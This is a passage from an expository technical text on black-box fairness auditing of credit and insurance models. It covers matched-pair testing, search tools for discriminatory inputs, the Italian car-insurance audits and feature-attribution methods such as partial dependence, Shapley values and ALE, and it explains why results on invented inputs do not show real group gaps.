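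The calculation doesn't depend on the number of possible applications, so 738 pairs are enough whether the model has seven variables or seven hundred, as long as the auditor draws them independently from Q rather than picking ones that look promising.

The result applies only to the domain share under Q. If 4% of uniformly drawn pairs flip, the share among the bank's real applicants could be zero or 40%, depending on where the flips lie and who applies. If none of the 738 pairs flips, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the domain share is below about 0.4%. The schema allows some 15 billion pairs, so about 60 million could still flip.

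### Twenty systems under test

Galhotra and colleagues ran Themis on 20 models trained with eight learning methods. They trained each model either on the Adult census table, to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, or on a German table of people with good and bad credit. Twelve of the models used methods designed to avoid discrimination by race or gender.

One decision tree was built to avoid gender discrimination in the census data. Its group score for gender was 0.52%, but its causal score was 11.27%. The designers had reduced the difference between the groups' overall rates, and the flips in each direction nearly cancelled out. The same tree had a causal score of 38.4% for race, which it had not been designed to protect. Except for logistic regression, the ordinary methods typically discriminated less than the ones designed for fairness.

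The estimates are less precise than their two decimal places suggest. In seven places, the published group score is higher than the causal score, for example 3.94% against 2.41% for one credit model. The true group score can't be higher than the true causal score, so at least one estimate in each pair must be inaccurate.

A model can also score low because it refuses almost every application, so a low score alone is weak evidence of fairness. If a model refuses 99% of random applications, at most 2% of its matched pairs can flip, because every flipped pair contains one approval. An auditor should therefore report the approval rate along with the score. If the rate is very low, the auditor can also report the score under a Q with more creditworthy applicants.

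The abstract of the Themis paper says that techniques for removing discrimination sometimes discriminate against as much as 98% of an "input subdomain". This is a share of possible inputs, not of people. In the results, changing the country of birth, the race or both changes the prediction for 98.1% of possible inputs. Themis weights these inputs equally, so a combination with a rare birthplace counts as much as one with "United States", although most people in the Adult table were born there. The table has about 40 countries and five races, so each input has up to about 200 alternatives, and it counts towards the 98.1% if any one of them changes the prediction. The same model, which used no fairness technique, scored 0.05% for race alone. Among models designed to be fair, the highest score in the results was 77.2%, for gender, marital status and race together.

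### Searching for flipped pairs

Sampling random pairs is an inefficient way to find flips if only one pair in 100,000 has one, so several later tools search for flips instead. Most first find some flipped pairs anywhere in the domain, then make small changes to those pairs to find more nearby.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MAFT*, credit the tool Aequitas with introducing this two-stage search. The first stage samples inputs at random, which requires only the permitted values, so the loan auditor could do the same. The second stage starts from a flipped pair, changes other variables a little at a time, and favours the changes that have produced flips before.

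Wang and colleagues' own tool, MAFT, replaces much of this trial and error with estimated gradients. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as each variable changes. MAFT estimates it by adding a small amount h to variable i and calculating

(f(x + h in variable i) − f(x)) / h

MAFT then uses the estimates to direct the search. Wang and colleagues report that it found almost 15 times as many discriminatory inputs as Aequitas on 14 benchmarks from seven datasets. But MAFT needs the model's output probabilities. If the bank's API returns only "approve" or "refuse", adding £1,000 to an income usually changes nothing and the estimated gradient is zero. MAFT also starts from records in a real dataset. Each gradient takes one query for the original input and one for each variable, or eight for the loan model. MAFT sends the altered inputs as a batch, which saves time but doesn't reduce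 the cost for an auditor who pays for each query.

Latent Imitator, a tool from Xiao and colleagues, searches for realistic pairs near the model's decision boundary, where a small change is most likely to alter the answer. It uses a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which one neural network learns to produce artificial records while another learns to tell them from real ones. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called a latent vector, into a record. Latent Imitator queries the model on many such records, keeps those the model classifies with a score above 0.7, and fits a flat boundary between the latent vectors that lead to approval and those that lead to refusal. It then moves new latent vectors onto that boundary, tries points on either side, and flips the protected attribute in the resulting records. Xiao and colleagues report that it found, on average, 9.42 times as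 many discriminatory inputs as six earlier tools. But the loan auditor can't train the GAN, because training requires real records.

Du and Chen (2025), in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*, add a step that other search tools can use. They estimate which ordinary variable the protected attribute affects most strongly, such as marital status in the case of age. The two inputs in a pair may then differ in both the protected attribute and that variable, and the search changes only the remaining variables. Adding this step improved the original tool in 93% of 1,296 combinations of dataset, model, search tool and other settings. The method needs training data for the causal estimate and test records as starting points. It also widens the definition of a discriminatory pair, which by itself makes such pairs easier to find. If a 25-year-old single applicant and a 50-year-old married one get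 different answers, the cause could be marital status alone.

These tools all produce flipped pairs, and their developers compare the tools mainly by how many pairs they find and how quickly. An auditor needs only one good pair to support an existence claim. Thousands more can show which applicants the problem affects, but not how common it is, because the tools concentrate their search where flips are frequent. To get both a striking example and a domain share, an auditor needs a search and a separate random sample.

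When several protected attributes matter, the auditor can compare more than two versions of an application. In *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025) count how many clearly different scores a model gives to people who differ only in protected attributes. For one model trained on the Adult table, with 90 combinations of those attributes, the worst cases they found averaged about 18 separate groups of scores. Their search uses the network's weights, which the loan auditor lacks, but anyone who can see scores can send all 90 versions of an application and count the groups.

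### Whether unrealistic pairs matter

Xiao and colleagues built Latent Imitator to avoid unrealistic pairs, such as the 10-year-old borrowers mentioned earlier. A model might treat such applicants unequally without harming anyone, so counting them can misstate how fair the model is in practice.

Galhotra and colleagues accept that changing one variable and leaving the rest alone can create unrepresentative inputs, but they argue that limiting tests to real-world inputs can hide discrimination. For example, a bank that tests only on its present customers won't learn how its model treats people who aren't yet customers.

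If changing only an applicant's sex changes the model's answer, the model uses sex, even if the applicant's profile is absurd. But showing how the model could treat a real woman requires a realistic pair of applicants. Applicants who are merely unusual belong in both tests, since they are often the people whom discrimination law is meant to protect. An audit of Italian car insurance, for example, included drivers born in Laos, although only 69 Laotian citizens lived in Italy, and found that they paid more.

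### Car insurance in Italy

*Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance* (Fabris, Mishler and colleagues, 2021) reports that audit. EU law forbids insurers to set prices by gender, and in 2014 the Italian insurance regulator asked them to stop using country of birth. Insurers may still collect both. A matched pair tests this kind of rule directly, because the rule prohibits using the variable but does not require equal average prices for each group.

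Comparison websites let outsiders run such tests, but ordinary customers can't easily do so. AlgorithmWatch's *Costly birthplace* quotes a customer, Enwerenezor, who can no longer see the price difference because the insurers' systems link personal details to the Italian tax code.

Fabris and colleagues built 2,592 profiles, one for each combination of seven variables: gender, birthplace, age, city of residence, type of car, annual mileage and claims history. They removed the 432 in which an 18-year-old drove a powerful car, which Italian law forbids, and submitted the other 2,160 to a popular comparison website in July 2020. The website returned 19,608 quotes from nine companies.

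Prices on a live website can change for reasons unrelated to the driver. To limit the effect of such changes, Fabris and colleagues sent the 12 combinations of gender and birthplace for each profile one after another, in random order, then repeated the first query as a control. Because of a design flaw, they collected controls for only 71 of the 180 blocks of queries, but these were enough to show how much the price of an identical request varied.

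In *Testing software for non-discrimination* (2025), Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues repeated the audit in January 2024 with 7,680 queries. They added marital status, education and profession, and replaced the earlier foreign birthplaces with Morocco and China, where Italy's largest African and Asian communities come from. The website blocked automated queries despite their efforts to spread them across internet addresses, so they dropped some values and entered some profiles by hand.

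The table compares the average of the five cheapest quotes for each profile. A positive difference means the first person in the comparison had the higher average.

| Comparison | Median difference, 2020 | Pairs within €5, 2020 | Median difference, 2024 | Pairs within €5, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Born in Rome or Milan | €7 | 5% | €2 | 71% |
| Born in Naples or Milan | €53 | 6% | €113 | 4% |
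| Born in Romania or Milan | €39 | 9% | not tested | not tested |
| Born in Ghana or Milan | €84 | 5% | not tested | not tested |
| Born in Laos or Milan | €78 | 6% | not tested | not tested |
| Born in Morocco or Milan | not tested | not tested | €252 | 0% |
| Born in China or Milan | not tested | not tested | €128 | 4% |
| Female or male | €0 | 39% | €0 | 78% |
| Identical queries | €0 | 89% | €0 | 98% |

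The evidence that birthplace affects quotes is strong in both years, because the differences are much larger than the variation between identical queries. They mostly favour people born in Milan. In extreme cases in 2020, a driver born in Laos was quoted €1,000 more than an otherwise identical driver born in Milan. The text of the 2024 paper gives €200 as the average extra charge for drivers born in Morocco, but its tables give €148 for the cheapest quote and €371 for the average of the five cheapest.

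The median difference between the quotes for men and women was zero in both years, but this hid differences within individual pairs. In 2020, only 39% of the pairs had quotes within €5 of each other, compared with 89% of the controls. Some women were quoted more than the matching men and others less, so the differences cancelled out, as the flips did in the decision tree. Many of the largest gaps arose because a company was missing from the results. In the 5% of pairs where the cheapest quote most favoured the man, the company that offered it to him was missing from the woman's page 84% of the time.

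The website might cause such gaps, so Fabris and colleagues also collected 288 quotes directly from one insurer. Gender and birthplace influenced its prices too. Four of the nine companies seemed to use neither, which suggests that the website wasn't the only cause and that an insurer can do business without them.

The medians give every profile in the grid the same weight. A fifth of the 2020 profiles were of 18-year-olds, and Fabris and colleagues acknowledge that very young drivers and those with poor claims records are rare among real policyholders. The grid also changed between the audits, so the increase from €53 to €113 for people born in Naples doesn't show that the surcharge doubled.

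### Family benefits in France

In 2023, La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights group, tested the system that France's family-benefits agency uses to choose which recipients to inspect. The system gives recipients a risk score between 0 and 1 and covers households with about 32 million people. The group compared the scores of typical, invented recipients and found that low income, unemployment and reliance on minimum-income benefits all raised the score.

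The group had obtained the source code of versions that the agency used between 2010 and 2018, so it could see which variables raised the score and by how much, then choose profiles that illustrated the effect. The loan auditor would have to discover those variables through queries. The group's profiles also differed in several respects at once, so comparing a well-paid employee with an unemployed single parent shows the combined effect of those differences. In October 2024, the group and 14 other organisations asked France's highest administrative court to stop the agency from using the system.

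### Discrimination through other variables

If the bank removes sex from its model, both applicants in every pair that differs only in sex will get the same answer, because sex is no longer an input. The model may still use a proxy, a permitted variable that carries information about sex. Suppose it refuses most applicants with less than three years in their job, and women who apply have more often changed jobs after having children. It will then refuse more women, even though changing only an applicant's sex never changes the answer. Galhotra and colleagues cite Amazon's same-day delivery service, which didn't explicitly consider race but left out minority neighbourhoods because race correlated with other variables.

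Under European law, using sex to set a price is direct discrimination, while using another variable that affects one sex more is indirect discrimination, which can be lawful if there is a good reason for it. Fabris and colleagues cite official guidelines that let insurers charge more for larger engines even if men drive more powerful cars. If matched profiles that differ only in sex get the same price, that is therefore evidence against direct discrimination but not against indirect discrimination.

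To detect discrimination through a proxy by comparing pairs of inputs, the auditor would have to change the proxy together with the protected attribute. *Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small hiring program that discriminates this way. The program's only inputs are an applicant's college rank, where a lower number is better, and years of experience. It hires anyone with a rank of 5 or less, and anyone else whose experience minus rank is above −5. In the simulated population, belonging to one ethnic group adds 5 to the rank. Someone outside that group with a rank of 17 and 13 years of experience is hired, because 13 − 17 = −4. If the same person belonged to the group, their rank would be 22 and the difference would be −9, so they wouldn't be hired.

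Two applicants who differ only in ethnicity always get the same decision here, because the program doesn't receive ethnicity. When Akash and colleagues changed the rank as well, 2,250 of 30,000 simulated applicants got a different decision. This tests what Chen and colleagues call counterfactual fairness, which changes the protected attribute and everything it affects. But Akash and colleagues knew that ethnicity added exactly 5 to the rank because that was how their simulation worked. The loan auditor can easily show that years in the job affect the decision, but would need outside evidence to say how much of the difference in job length between real applicants is due to sex.

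Linked variables complicate even tests for direct discrimination. In the Adult table, changing only "male" to "female" can produce a record of a female husband. If the prediction changes, the model may be reacting to sex or to a contradiction that was absent from its training data. Akash and colleagues also change "husband" to "wife", which makes the record consistent, but then either change could have altered the prediction.

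Sometimes the auditor can avoid this choice by using only applications that make sense with both values. To compare ages 25 and 55 in the loan model, for example, the auditor can limit years in the job to nine, the most a 25-year-old could have if nobody starts work before 16. Both applicants are then possible and differ only in age. This test leaves out 55-year-olds who have spent decades in the same job, and the auditor should state that limit next to the result.

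## Measuring which variables matter

A matched pair shows whether the model's answer changes between two values of one variable. The auditor may also want to know how the answer changes over the variable's whole range, or which of the seven variables affects it most. Standard methods exist for both questions, but most average the model's answers over many applications, so the result depends on which applications the auditor sends. The examples assume that the bank's API returns a score. If it returns only decisions, the auditor can count an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0.

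### Individual curves and their average

To draw an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, the auditor takes one application, replaces one variable with a series of values, and plots the answers. For application x_i and variable j, the curve is

ICE_i(v) = f(x_i with variable j set to v)

Despite the name, this involves no averaging. A curve for income in steps of £10,000 takes 21 queries. For a 34-year-old employed woman with six years in her job, £4,000 in savings and a request for £10,000, the curve might show the score rising from 41 to 66 as her income goes from £20,000 to £40,000. This result is true of the model regardless of who the bank's real applicants are.

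Partial dependence is the average of many ICE curves:

PD(v) = (1/N) Σ f(x_i with variable j set to v)

The auditor draws N applications, sets the variable being measured to a value v in all of them, queries the model on each, averages the answers, and repeats this for the next value. With 500 applications and 21 incomes, this takes 10,500 queries. Each average is over all the other variables, in the combinations that occur in the 500 applications.

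Koshiyama and colleagues list partial dependence at Level 2, but calculating it requires averaging the model's output over N applications drawn from some distribution. If the auditor invents those applications, the curve describes the model under the artificial distribution Q.

This can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the score is

f = x1(x2 − 0.3)

where x1 is the amount requested and x2 is the applicant's savings, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so that x2 = 0.3 means £30,000. Asking for more money raises the score of anyone with more than £30,000 in savings and lowers it for anyone with less. Each ICE curve for x1 is a straight line with slope x2 − 0.3, so the slope of the partial dependence is the mean of x2 minus 0.3. An auditor who draws savings uniformly gets a mean of 0.5 and a slope of +0.2, and reports that larger requests raise the score on average. If real applicants have mean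 savings of £10,000, the slope among them is 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2. Sending more queries won't help, because a million draws from Q would only estimate +0.2 more precisely.

The individual curves remain correct under any distribution, with a slope of +0.6 at savings of £90,000 and −0.2 at £10,000. The auditor should therefore plot them along with their average. If some rise and others fall, the average depends on the mix of applicants. In this example the slopes run from −0.3 to +0.7, so the real average must lie in that range, but the auditor can't narrow it down without information about savings.

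If all the ICE curves are parallel, the partial dependence has the same shape under every distribution. This happens when the model adds up a separate contribution from each variable. If every curve rises, the partial dependence also rises under every distribution. But the auditor can check only a sample of curves. Even if no curve in the sample falls, the real applicants could be concentrated among the few falling curves that the sample missed, as with the matched pairs.

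### Permutation importance

Permutation importance, which Breiman introduced in 2001, ranks variables by how much worse the model predicts when one of them is scrambled. For variable j it is

VI_j = Σ [L(y_i, f(x_i with variable j shuffled)) − L(y_i, f(x_i))]

where y_i is the true outcome and L is the penalty for a wrong prediction. The tester calculates the model's total error on a set of records, shuffles one column so that each record gets another record's value, and calculates the error again. The loan auditor has no true outcomes and so can't do this.

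There is a version without outcomes. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, prove that for a model that predicts perfectly, with squared error as the penalty, the average importance equals

E[(f(X) − f(X with variable j redrawn))²]

The auditor can calculate this for any model, but for an imperfect one it measures how sensitive the model's answer is to the variable rather than how much the variable contributes to accuracy. The auditor draws an application from Q, redraws variable j, queries the model on both versions, squares the difference between the answers, and averages over many draws. The average covers the values of variable j as well as those of the other variables.

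If the API returns only decisions, the squared difference is 1 when the decision flips and 0 otherwise. Redrawing sex changes it only half the time, so its importance is half the causal discrimination score that Themis estimates.

The ranking of the variables can also depend on Q, even when the model stays the same. In the savings example, with both variables uniform and independent, the importance is 0.021 for the amount requested and 0.056 for savings, so savings matter 2.7 times as much. If real applicants' savings are instead spread evenly between £0 and £20,000, the importance is 0.0072 for the amount requested and 0.0022 for savings, so the amount requested matters more than three times as much.

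Koshiyama and colleagues calculated importance separately for men and women in a mortgage model, and found that the loan amount and especially the applicant's income were considerably more relevant for women. They interpret this as a disparity in how the algorithm makes decisions, but sex was not an input, so the model applied the same function to everyone. The difference must come from the data, where men and women have different incomes and loan amounts.

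### Extrapolation

Shuffling a column also creates combinations that the model never saw in training, where its answers are extrapolations. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, tested what this does to importance scores. They generated data from an equation, so that they knew how much each variable mattered:

y = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 + 0·x6 + 0.5·x7 + 0.8·x8 + 1.2·x9 + 1.5·x10 + noise

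Hooker and Mentch drew each variable uniformly between 0 and 1, independently except for x1 and x2, which had a correlation parameter of either 0 or 0.9. They repeatedly trained three models on 2,000 records: a random forest (which averages many decision trees), a neural network with 20 hidden units, and a linear model. They then ranked the variables by permutation importance.

All three models ranked the variables correctly without the correlation. When the correlation was added, the linear model still ranked them correctly, but the forests and the networks ranked x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, although all five have the same coefficient. They also often ranked x1 and x2 above x9, which has a larger coefficient. Correlated variables and a flexible model are together enough to cause the error, though neither is enough alone, and this combination is very common.

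Shuffling a variable's values to measure its importance can make an irrelevant variable look important. Hooker and Mentch generated 200 records in which y depends only on x1, while x2 is irrelevant but strongly correlated with x1. The records lie along the diagonal of a square, from low values of both variables to high values of both. Each decision tree in a random forest divides the square into rectangles and predicts the average outcome of the training records in each one. A rectangle that covers the empty corner, where x1 is low and x2 is high, contains records from one end of the diagonal or the other, so some trees predict a low outcome there and others a high one. Shuffling x2 moves many records into the empty corners, which changes the forest's predictions and makes x2 look important.

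Neural networks go wrong in a different way. When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them on such data, their predictions differed much more in the empty corners than near the records.

The loan auditor has a worse problem than someone who shuffles real records, because independent uniform draws cover the whole square even before any shuffling. As with unrealistic matched pairs, whether this makes the result wrong depends on the claim. Hooker and Mentch measure error against the equation that generated the data. For the auditor, the model's response in an empty corner counts as an error only if the importance score is meant to describe how the model treats applicants.

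The model's answer doesn't show whether it is an extrapolation. For ICE curves, Hooker and Mentch draw a solid line only where the value is plausible given the other variables, which normally requires estimating how the variables are related. The loan auditor can approximate this with known rules, by drawing a 25-year-old's curve for years in the job only from 0 to 9. This excludes impossible inputs but still allows very unlikely ones.

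### Restricting the permutations

Borgonovo and colleagues, whose paper appeared in April 2026, propose shuffling in a way that keeps each new record close to the real ones. Their main method has four steps:

1. Convert each variable to a normal distribution, using the ranks of its values.
2. Predict the converted variable j from all the others, and keep the prediction errors.
3. Shuffle the errors among the records and add them back to the predictions.
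4. Convert the results back to the original scale.

A 20-year-old then gets a job length typical of 20-year-olds. If the variables depend on each other as they would in a multivariate normal distribution (a Gaussian copula), the new records follow the same distribution as the originals. A second method applies the same conversion to artificial copies of the variables, known as knockoffs, and has a similar guarantee.

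In a linear regression with interaction terms on the Boston Housing data, ordinary shuffling gave a zoning variable an importance of about 220. That is more than twice the variance of the house prices, 84.3, so the model must have been making absurd predictions. The figure fell to 0.72 with the restricted shuffle and to 54 with knockoffs. Extrapolation had little effect on a random forest trained on the same data. But in a rerun of Hooker and Mentch's simulation, ordinary shuffling inflated the importance of x1 and x2 for the forest, while the network's figures stayed close to those for uncorrelated variables. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of model the bank uses therefore can't predict how much extrapolation will matter, and might not be able to even if they knew.

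Restricted importance also depends on how much a variable can vary once the others are fixed. In Hooker and Mentch's equation, x1 and x3 have the same coefficient, but when x1 and x2 are correlated, the correct restricted importance is 0.033 for x1 and 0.176 for x3. The value for x1 is lower because x1 can vary little once x2 is fixed. Two correlated variables can therefore both look unimportant, even if the model relies heavily on what they have in common.

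Both methods start from a table of real inputs, which the loan auditor doesn't have. Running them on invented applications achieves nothing if the auditor drew each variable independently, because the other variables then don't predict variable j and the restricted shuffle is the same as the ordinary one.

### Shapley values

The methods so far describe the model over many applications. Shapley values explain a single answer, by dividing the difference between one applicant's score and the average score among the applicant's variables. The idea comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, give the formula for M variables as

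φ_j = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × (v(S with j added) − v(S))

The sum runs over every set S of variables that doesn't include j. The function v(S) is the average score when the variables in S keep the applicant's values and the others vary. With these weights, φ_j is the average change in v when the auditor fixes variable j, taken over every possible order of fixing the variables one at a time at the applicant's values.

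The loan model has seven variables, which form 2⁷ = 128 possible sets. For each set S, the auditor can draw 1,000 applications from Q, overwrite the variables in S with the applicant's values, query the model and average the scores. This takes about two minutes at a thousand queries a second. The number of sets doubles with each new variable, so Aas and colleagues consider the exact calculation impractical beyond about ten variables. Kernel SHAP, a popular approximation, uses a sample of the sets.

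An applicant who asks for the maximum amount (x1 = 1) and has £10,000 in savings (x2 = 0.1) gets a score of 1 × (0.1 − 0.3) = −0.2. The table shows the calculation for two populations in which requests average half the maximum and are unrelated to savings.

| | Uniform savings (mean £50,000) | Real applicants (mean £10,000) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| v with nothing fixed | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| v with the amount fixed | 0.2 | −0.2 |
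| v with savings fixed | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| v with both fixed | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Shapley value of the amount | 0 | −0.1 |
| Shapley value of savings | −0.3 | 0 |

The applicant's low score is entirely due to savings under the auditor's Q, but entirely due to the amount when the applicant is compared with real applicants, whose average savings are £10,000. Koshiyama and colleagues mention Shapley values as a Level 4 technique, although calculating them involves the same kind of average as partial dependence, which they place at Level 2.

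One version, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists as the single-reference value, does not use the input distribution. The variables outside S take their values from one fixed reference case, and v(S) is the model's output for the combined input. The loan auditor could pick two applicants, one approved and one refused, and divide the difference between their scores among the seven variables with 128 queries and no sampling error. The result holds for the model whatever P is, but it explains the refusal only relative to that approved applicant. The auditor should choose two applicants whose values can be combined without creating an impossible application.

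### Breaking correlations or keeping them

When variables are correlated, there are two ways to define v(S), and researchers disagree about which is right. Suppose S contains only age, and the applicant is 20. The auditor can let years in the job vary as they do among all applicants (the marginal version), which breaks the correlation with age, or only as they do among 20-year-olds (the conditional version), which keeps it. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions give the same value only if the variables are independent.

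Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for breaking the correlations between variables. They consider the model f(x1, x2) = x1, with data in which both variables are 0 or 1 and always equal. When both are 1, the model's output is ½ above average. The conditional version gives each variable a Shapley value of ¼, crediting x2 even though the model ignores it, because learning x2 reveals x1. The marginal version gives x2 a value of 0. More broadly, they argue that a model's inputs cause its output, so the way to measure an input's effect is to set that input and leave the others as they were. This doesn't require knowing how the variables cause each other in the outside world.

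Aas and colleagues argue for keeping the correlations. They think v(S) should be the best prediction of the applicant's score for someone who knows only the variables in S, and such a person would not imagine a 20-year-old with 30 years in a job. Borgonovo and colleagues found an extreme example of what can happen when the correlations are ignored. In the Boston Housing regression, one house had a predicted value of 6.0, but the marginal calculation gave its property-tax variable a Shapley value of 448. The calculation used mixtures of real houses, including one with a predicted price of −1,000.

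Experiments don't settle the dispute, because each side measures error against its own definition. Aas and colleagues simulated three correlated variables and a linear model, and found that Kernel SHAP, which assumes independence, was less accurate than all their alternatives once the correlation exceeded 0.05. They treated the conditional values as the true ones. Janzing and colleagues also used linear models, and found the marginal version more accurate. They defined the correct value for each variable as its coefficient times its distance from the mean, which the marginal version is designed to calculate.

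Whether to break the correlations between variables or condition on them depends on what the auditor wants to claim. To show that the model uses sex, the auditor should break the correlations, since the conditional version can give sex a nonzero value even if the model never receives it. That property could be useful to an auditor looking for discrimination through a proxy. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems with both approaches. Conditioning requires an additional model of how the variables are related, and breaking the correlations forces the audited model to extrapolate. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third approach, in which changing one variable also changes the variables it affects. This approach separates direct from indirect effects, but it requires knowing which variables affect which.

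In practice, the loan auditor can calculate only the marginal version under Q. All four of Aas and colleagues' methods for estimating the conditional distribution use training data. Even the marginal version, as Janzing and colleagues define it, draws the remaining variables from their real joint distribution, including the correlations among them. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they recommend reporting which version and which reference distribution a study used. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

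### Accumulated local effects

Accumulated local effects (ALE) are an alternative to partial dependence that avoids most extrapolation. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, defines them as

ALE(v) = ∫ E[∂f/∂x_j given x_j = z] dz − constant

where the integral runs from the variable's lowest value up to v. To estimate this for the amount requested, an analyst would:

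1. Divide the amounts into intervals with about the same number of records in each.
2. Take each record in an interval, query the model with the amount at the top of the interval and again at the bottom, and subtract.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the highest, and shift the curve so that its mean is zero.

The method moves each record only to the ends of its own interval, so the record stays close to a real case. It takes two queries per record, or 1,000 for 500 records, compared with 10,500 for the partial dependence curve above.

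Apley tested ALE and partial dependence on 200 records in which x2 was nearly equal to x1 and the outcome was x1 + x2². With a decision tree fitted to these records, the ALE curves were close to the true effects, but partial dependence was far too high at small values of x1 because it averaged in the tree's predictions from a corner of the input space that held no records. In 50 repetitions with neural networks and noisier data, the ALE curves were close to the truth every time, while many of the partial dependence curves were of little use.

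The third step averages over the other variables, and it needs a sample because the records in each interval show which values of those variables occur with that amount. In the savings example, the slope of the ALE curve at a given amount is the mean savings of people who request that amount, minus 0.3. If the auditor draws the two variables independently, the slope is +0.2 everywhere, the same as for partial dependence. If real applicants who request more also have more savings, so that the mean of x2 is 0.6 times x1, the slope rises from −0.3 for the smallest requests to +0.3 for the largest, and the curve is U-shaped. If requests are also spread evenly, the partial dependence among these applicants is flat, because their overall mean savings are 0.3.

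Apley discusses a similar case and considers it largely academic which curve is more revealing, because when two variables interact strongly, one should look at both together. The loan auditor can do that without a sample by querying the model on a grid of amounts and savings for one applicant, keeping the applicant's other details fixed. The results would show that the effect of the amount changes direction at £30,000.

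ALE is still somewhat useful when the applications are invented. If the auditor has built the rule about age and job length into Q, ALE rarely produces applications that break it. Partial dependence, by contrast, assigns every age to every application, so it produces many 20-year-old applicants with decades in a job.

### Plots in fairness audits

Hansen and Loftus (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Auditing*, ask whether audits that rely only on a model's inputs and outputs are "a lost cause". They focus on partial dependence and ICE plots, and give four reasons why an audit based on them can miss unfairness. The plots depend on the data used to draw them; they can't show a variable that the model doesn't take as an input; averaging can hide interactions between variables; and the people in the data may be a biased sample.

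Hansen and Loftus simulated a hiring process with 2,000 job seekers. In it, 23% of one gender apply, compared with 63% of the other. Experience grows with age at different rates for the two genders, and the chance of an interview rises with age for one gender and falls for the other. They trained one model on experience alone and another on experience, age and gender. A partial dependence plot of the first model shows only that more experience helps, not why one gender has less of it.

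Hansen and Loftus's conclusion is correct for a model that takes only experience, and it applies to every method in this section, as it did to matched pairs. Interactions are a less serious problem. If age raises men's scores and lowers women's by the same amount, a partial dependence plot for age that averages over equal numbers of men and women is flat. But two ICE curves for applicants who differ only in sex would show the opposite slopes, and they also use only inputs and outputs. Hansen and Loftus acknowledge that ICE plots help somewhat here.

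They also question the use of any model-agnostic explanation method in a black-box audit, but their only evidence is one simulation, which doesn't support so broad a claim, and they leave Shapley values for future work. The Italian insurance audits used only inputs and outputs, and still produced strong evidence that birthplace affected prices.

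## Why group gaps and error rates cannot be read off artificial inputs

The approval rate among a bank's real applicants is a sum over every possible application x:

approval rate = Σ P(x) f(x)

Here f(x) is 1 if the model approves application x and 0 if it refuses, or the probability of approval if the model has a random element. The auditor can learn f(x) for any application by sending it to the model. No number of queries reveals P(x), because the model's answer doesn't depend on how often the bank receives x. A trained model's answers sometimes leak details of its training data, but these don't establish P(x), since the same model could serve any population of applicants.

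To calculate the gap between women and men, the auditor needs the distribution within each sex:

gap = Σ P(x given female) f(x, female) − Σ P(x given male) f(x, male)

where x now stands for the other six variables. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, point out that such a gap depends jointly on the model and the data distribution, and that unequal treatment hardly affects it in regions where few real cases fall. Their auditor therefore starts with a pool of real inputs and chooses which ones to send. They describe their guarantees as "distribution-free", but this means only that the guarantees hold whatever distribution the pool comes from. The auditor still needs the pool.

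### A gap that changes direction

Take a simplified model that knows only whether an applicant belongs to group A or B and whether their income is low or high. It has a random element and approves these shares of applicants:

| | Low income | High income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | 20% | 80% |
| Group B | 30% | 70% |

The auditor can estimate all four numbers as precisely as the budget allows. They show that the model uses group membership, favouring B by 10 points among people with low incomes and A by 10 points among people with high incomes, regardless of who applies.

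Which group has the higher overall approval rate depends on the share of each group with high incomes. If that share is a for group A and b for group B, the model approves 0.2 + 0.6a of group A and 0.3 + 0.4b of group B, so the gap is 0.6a − 0.4b − 0.1.

| High incomes in A | High incomes in B | Approval rate for A | Approval rate for B | Gap (A minus B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
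| 80% | 30% | 68% | 42% | +26 points |
| 30% | 80% | 38% | 62% | −24 points |
| 100% | 0% | 80% | 30% | +50 points |
| 0% | 100% | 20% | 70% | −50 points |

An auditor who draws low and high incomes equally often will report no gap. Without knowing real incomes, the auditor can't rule out any true gap from −50 to +50 points. More queries would make the estimate of zero more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to the true gap.

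The full loan model is worse in this respect because it outputs only yes or no. Suppose the auditor has found one approved and one refused application for each sex. All the real women could resemble the refused woman and all the real men the approved man, or the reverse, so any gap in approval rates from −100 to +100 percentage points is consistent with these outputs. The extremes are implausible, but ruling them out requires knowing something about who applies.

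### Models that ignore the protected attribute

Galhotra and colleagues describe loan software that uses only income and savings. In their example, older people have more of both on average, so the software gives loans to a higher fraction of older applicants even though it doesn't use age. They call a group or causal discrimination score "apparent" when the tester calculates it on part of the input domain, such as the applications typical of a bank's customers. Despite the name, apparent discrimination isn't imaginary, and they consider it important to measure.

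Suppose a model approves everyone who earns at least £30,000 and rejects everyone else. If 40% of applicants under 40 earn that much, compared with 65% of those aged 40 or over, the older group's approval rate is 25 percentage points higher. An auditor who draws age and income independently will find no gap apart from sampling error, because the invented younger and older applicants have the same income distribution.

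If Q makes the protected attribute independent of all the other variables, the two groups differ only in that attribute. For any model, the group gap under Q then equals the average difference within matched pairs. This gap is zero for every model that ignores the attribute, no matter how strong the proxies are in the real data.

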